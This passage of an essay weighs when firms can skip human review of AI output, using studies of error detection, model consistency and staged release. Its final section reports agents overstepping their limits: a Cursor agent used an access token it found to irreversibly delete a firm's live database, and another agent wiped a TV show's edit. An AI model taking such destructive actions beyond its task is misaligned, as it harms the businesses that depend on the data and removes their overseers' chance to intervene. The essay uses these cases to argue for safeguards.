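The value of d varies widely for both human and AI reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors in Biro's experiment caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a relative drop of 88%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the AI reviewers caught between 30 and 71 of them.

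These studies counted different kinds of error, so the figures are only rough guides to how many critical errors a reviewer would catch. The last column assumes that p is 0.001 and a review costs €20.

| Review | Share of errors caught | Loss below which skipping review is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors editing AI-drafted replies | About 30% | €66,700 |
| Best AI reviewer of psychology papers | 71% | €28,200 |
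| People editing speech-recognition notes | About 88% | €22,700 |

The limit is highest when reviewers are worst, because a review that catches few errors isn't worth much money. That higher limit doesn't make the output any safer. If errors are expensive and reviewers miss most of them, the firm should consider having a person do the work from scratch. If p is 0.01 and reviewers catch 70% of critical errors, three in 1,000 reviewed outputs still contain one. A translator who charges €100 and makes such an error in one text in 1,000 is then cheaper once an error costs more than €40,000.

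Experience may also matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false details, but the least experienced left them in. One error is very little evidence, but a hospital could easily measure d separately for junior and senior staff.

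Reviewers also catch more errors when they spend longer, so d rises with c. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could check drafts against a company's statement one line at a time. It caught 32% of the faulty drafts after one check, 48% after three and 100% after nine. The researchers counted each check as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. On those figures, checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes and saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts are faulty.

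However, a reviewer can also check only part of a draft. If 5% of the drafts were faulty, releasing them all unchecked would lose an average of 30 minutes per draft. Checking every line would reduce the loss to 27 minutes, and a single check would reduce it to about 23, including the errors it missed, because the reviewer's first choice of what to check was better than chance. The best number of checks is uncertain because the study had 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort. Still, a pump maker that can't fully review every page may benefit from having someone compare only the pressure values.

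### Losses that the rule should not decide

The rule treats a rare injury as equivalent to many small financial losses, so it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to skip review when a mistake could kill someone, take away a legal right, or harm people who did not accept the risk.

The pump maker saves €20 by skipping a review, but the mechanic is the one who risks injuring his hands. If the firm counts only what it would have to pay, L could be little more than the excess on its insurance policy. Including the mechanic's loss gives a fairer number, but he still gets none of the savings and nobody has asked him whether he accepts the risk. The average is also misleading when a loss would bankrupt the firm, even if the chance of that loss is only one in 1,000.

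In American health care, the eCFR requires a translator to review critical texts and makes no exception for cost. The same section shows how demanding real consent can be. A patient may choose to have an accompanying adult interpret, but only if the patient requests this in private with a qualified interpreter present, the adult agrees, the provider documents the arrangement, and relying on that adult is appropriate in the circumstances. Someone who picks up a machine-translated leaflet gets none of these protections.

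For texts like these, the first review should be compulsory, but a firm can still use the rule to decide whether a second is worth paying for.

### Six conditions

The rule needs a value for p, and a sample gives a useful estimate only if the work has certain features. The rule also needs a review that can prevent harm. Translation largely meets the following six conditions. The entries are rough judgements about typical work.

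| Condition | Translation | Summaries | Legal advice | Code | Agents' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a source to check against | Yes | Yes, with a list of required facts | For quoted law, but not for missing law | Only the specification and tests | Only the instructions |
| Errors are local and countable | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Judges can recognise a good answer | Yes, if bilingual | Yes, if they know the field | Often only specialists | Mostly, by running it | Often only afterwards |
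| Future work resembles the sample | Within one type of text | Within one clinic | Rarely | Within one project | Rarely |
| Errors do not all occur together | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Correction can limit the harm | Yes, before release | Yes, before use | Yes, before the client acts | Usually | Only with a delay or an undo |

### Errors with nothing to check them against

Someone evaluating a translation has the whole source text and can check that every sentence was translated. A lawyer checking AI advice has less to compare it with. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can catch an invented citation or a misquoted ruling by searching a legal database. But if the advice leaves out a ruling that binds the court, the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research.

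Software doesn't fill this gap yet. Litvak's AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy, including more votes and different prompts, to help software judges find omissions in clinical notes. None made the judges reliable enough to use on single notes. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed omissions too, but at about the same rate as other errors.

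A narrower specification gives evaluators something to check the output against. The hospital has its list of required facts for summaries, and a law firm could ask only for the appeal deadline in one state's courts and attach the statute. But somebody has to know beforehand what the answer should include, and a client who asks whether to sign a lease may not know that the important question is who pays for the roof.

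*From Process to Evidence* makes the stronger claim that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because each is a particular piece of writing and a judgement about one doesn't carry over to others. That is right for a single brief in an unusual case, but when the same system writes 10,000 deadline letters with the same instructions, a random sample does show how often the letters are wrong. The manual's translation is also a particular piece of writing, and buyers have learned something from samples of such texts for years.

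When the output is code, tests partly replace the source text that an evaluator would check a translation against. A test shows whether the program gives the right result, but only in the cases somebody thought of. An error may also come from how two files work together, even when each is correct alone. An evaluator who counted errors line by line would find no single line to mark and would give both files full marks.

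### Judges who know less than the machine

An evaluator's marks are useful only if the evaluator would recognise a good answer. This is becoming harder to assume, even for simple work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Google researchers wrote using questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People who answered the original versions of the final questions, without calculators or other aids, were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, and they attributed all the remaining wrong answers to human error. The best AI model was right 97.8% of the time on the whole test.

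If one such person graded the best model's answers by comparing them with their own, many of the answers they marked wrong would be correct. An error marked by a single judge is therefore poor evidence against a very good system. Using two judges, with a third to settle disagreements, as in the hospital's scheme, would remove many of these grading mistakes.

It also helps that people and software tend to fail at different tasks. On the first, larger set of questions, people were least accurate on mathematical and logical tasks and most accurate on pictures, whereas models were least accurate on pictures. A firm could have software check the sums in a report and a person check the charts.

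For some expert work, an outcome check can replace the judge. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians don't have to judge such a proof by reading it, which few of them could do. Developers can likewise run a program and measure its speed without understanding how it works.

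Legal and medical advice rarely has such a check. A weak clause in a contract may cause no trouble until the partners have a dispute ten years later. A patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, so one outcome is little evidence of the advice's quality. Even a perfect proof checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one the client needed.

### Right once and right every time

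A release decision also depends on how consistently a system performs. Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 questions in groups of four versions, which set the same task with slightly different wording or pictures. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each version four times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries. When a question counted only if the model got it right on all 16 tries, they averaged 86%. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be right.

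If a patient summary contains 16 statements and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 39% of summaries will contain at least one error. A firm that used the 3% rate for single statements as p in the release rule would badly underestimate the risk from a whole summary.

The models did better than 61% because their errors clustered on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. A firm can often detect the inconsistent errors cheaply by running the same task several times and sending outputs that disagree to a person. This doesn't work for questions the system always gets wrong, because its answers may all agree.

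The 86% does not predict results on ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. But 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the difficulties were not specific to old models. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a narrower specification could limit the AI to written records and leave scans to staff. On groups of text-only questions, the nine best models were right every time in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 64% to 89% for questions with images. Even the best text result would be too low for releasing medicine doses without anyone reading them first.

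### When the system changes

A sample of last month's output is evidence about next month's only if the system stays the same, and the user may not notice when it changes. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing questions, but by the time they ran the final test, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital that had approved summaries from the old model would then have received summaries from the new one under the old name.

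Settings also matter. Many models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering, and less reasoning is faster and cheaper. The last two columns show how often each model was right all 16 times.

| Model | Right on single tries, highest effort | Right every time, highest effort | Right every time, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
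| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |

A firm that tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the highest effort and later chose low effort to save money would be relying on results from what is practically a different system. Upgrading to a newer model isn't always safe either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher than the older GPT-6 Astra at the highest effort but lower at low effort, though the low-effort difference is within the margin of error.

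A firm can sample again after every change. With 300 documents at €20 each, this costs €6,000 a time, or €72,000 a year if the supplier updates the model monthly. It is cheaper to run the new version on old documents whose required facts evaluators have already listed. This quickly shows whether the new version has lost an ability, but it can't reveal problems with kinds of documents that were not in the old set. A firm can also ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so this mainly delays the switch.

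The work can change even if the AI system doesn't. A clinic may start treating children, or a law firm may take on a client in another country. This happens all the time in legal advice, because the facts that make a case worth a lawyer's fee are often the ones that make it unlike earlier cases.

### One fault in thousands of outputs

Errors in translations tend to cluster, and Lommel and colleagues note that some occur only when another error triggers them. Clustering is a more serious problem when an AI system writes thousands of documents in the same way.

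Suppose a hospital produces 50,000 summaries a year and p is 0.001. If errors are independent, it can expect about 50 critical errors, scattered over the year. But p would also be 0.001 if an update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the AI list stopped medicines as current in every summary. The release rule gives the same answer in both cases, even though a hospital could look after 50 patients who had been given the wrong medicine over a year, but not thousands at once.

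Staged release is a good defence against this. The hospital could use the updated system for 100 summaries, have clinicians check them all, and then move on to 1,000. A fault in every summary would show up on the first day. A fault that affects one patient in 500, perhaps those on a rare medicine, would have about an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Staff may not notice some harms until long after full release.

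A second AI model can act as another check, because different models miss different errors. Litvak's AI reviewers together caught 22 more errors than the best of them alone. He did not measure false alarms, though, and pooling many reviewers probably increases them.

Models from different companies can share a fault. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three versions combined. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a firm should have people check some of the outputs on which models agree.

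### Actions that take effect at once

An editor can correct a translation before anyone reads it, but an AI agent that works directly on a company's systems may make changes before anyone can check them. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), published by ABC News, describes a case from April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the firm's live database, which was gone in about nine seconds.

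In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. The token worked like a password and gave access to everything in the account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent's command used a different route, which deleted the volume immediately and had no undo.

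Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups. Railway's chief executive said this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Crane said the whole episode lasted 30 hours. During that time, car rental companies were without three months of reservations.

An evaluator could have graded this error easily because it was critical and had a clear location. But the release rule assumes that a reviewer can catch an error before it does harm, and here d was zero because nobody had a chance to review anything. The agent's hundreds of correct changes to test code are almost no evidence of what it would do with a token for the live database.

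In response, Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, however it is requested. Its own AI assistant also lists destructive changes for the user to review before any are made. These measures let a reviewer check an action before it takes effect, much as they would check a draft translation. Railway also said it would make clearer how much access each token gives, so that an agent with a small job doesn't get access to everything.

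Some actions cannot be undone. A firm cannot take back an email once the customer has read it, and a payment may be hard to recover. Backups can also fail. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a finished season that could not air after an agent wiped it from the production server. Code is usually easier to restore, but reverting a flawed change does not undo the theft of customer data while the flaw was there.

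The number of actions is another difficulty. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of a critical error, a job with 200 actions has about an 18% chance of at least one. Reviewing all 200 at €20 each would cost €4,000. A firm can instead sort actions as the pump maker sorts texts, letting the agent read files freely but requiring a person's approval before it deletes, pays or publishes. The tools have to enforce those categories, because an instruction alone would not have stopped an agent that found a token on the disk.

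The person who approves the action also needs to understand it. A request to delete a storage volume identified only by a long code looks the same whether the volume holds test data or a company's only list of bookings. A reviewer who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may well approve deleting the bookings too, unless the request shows what the volume holds.
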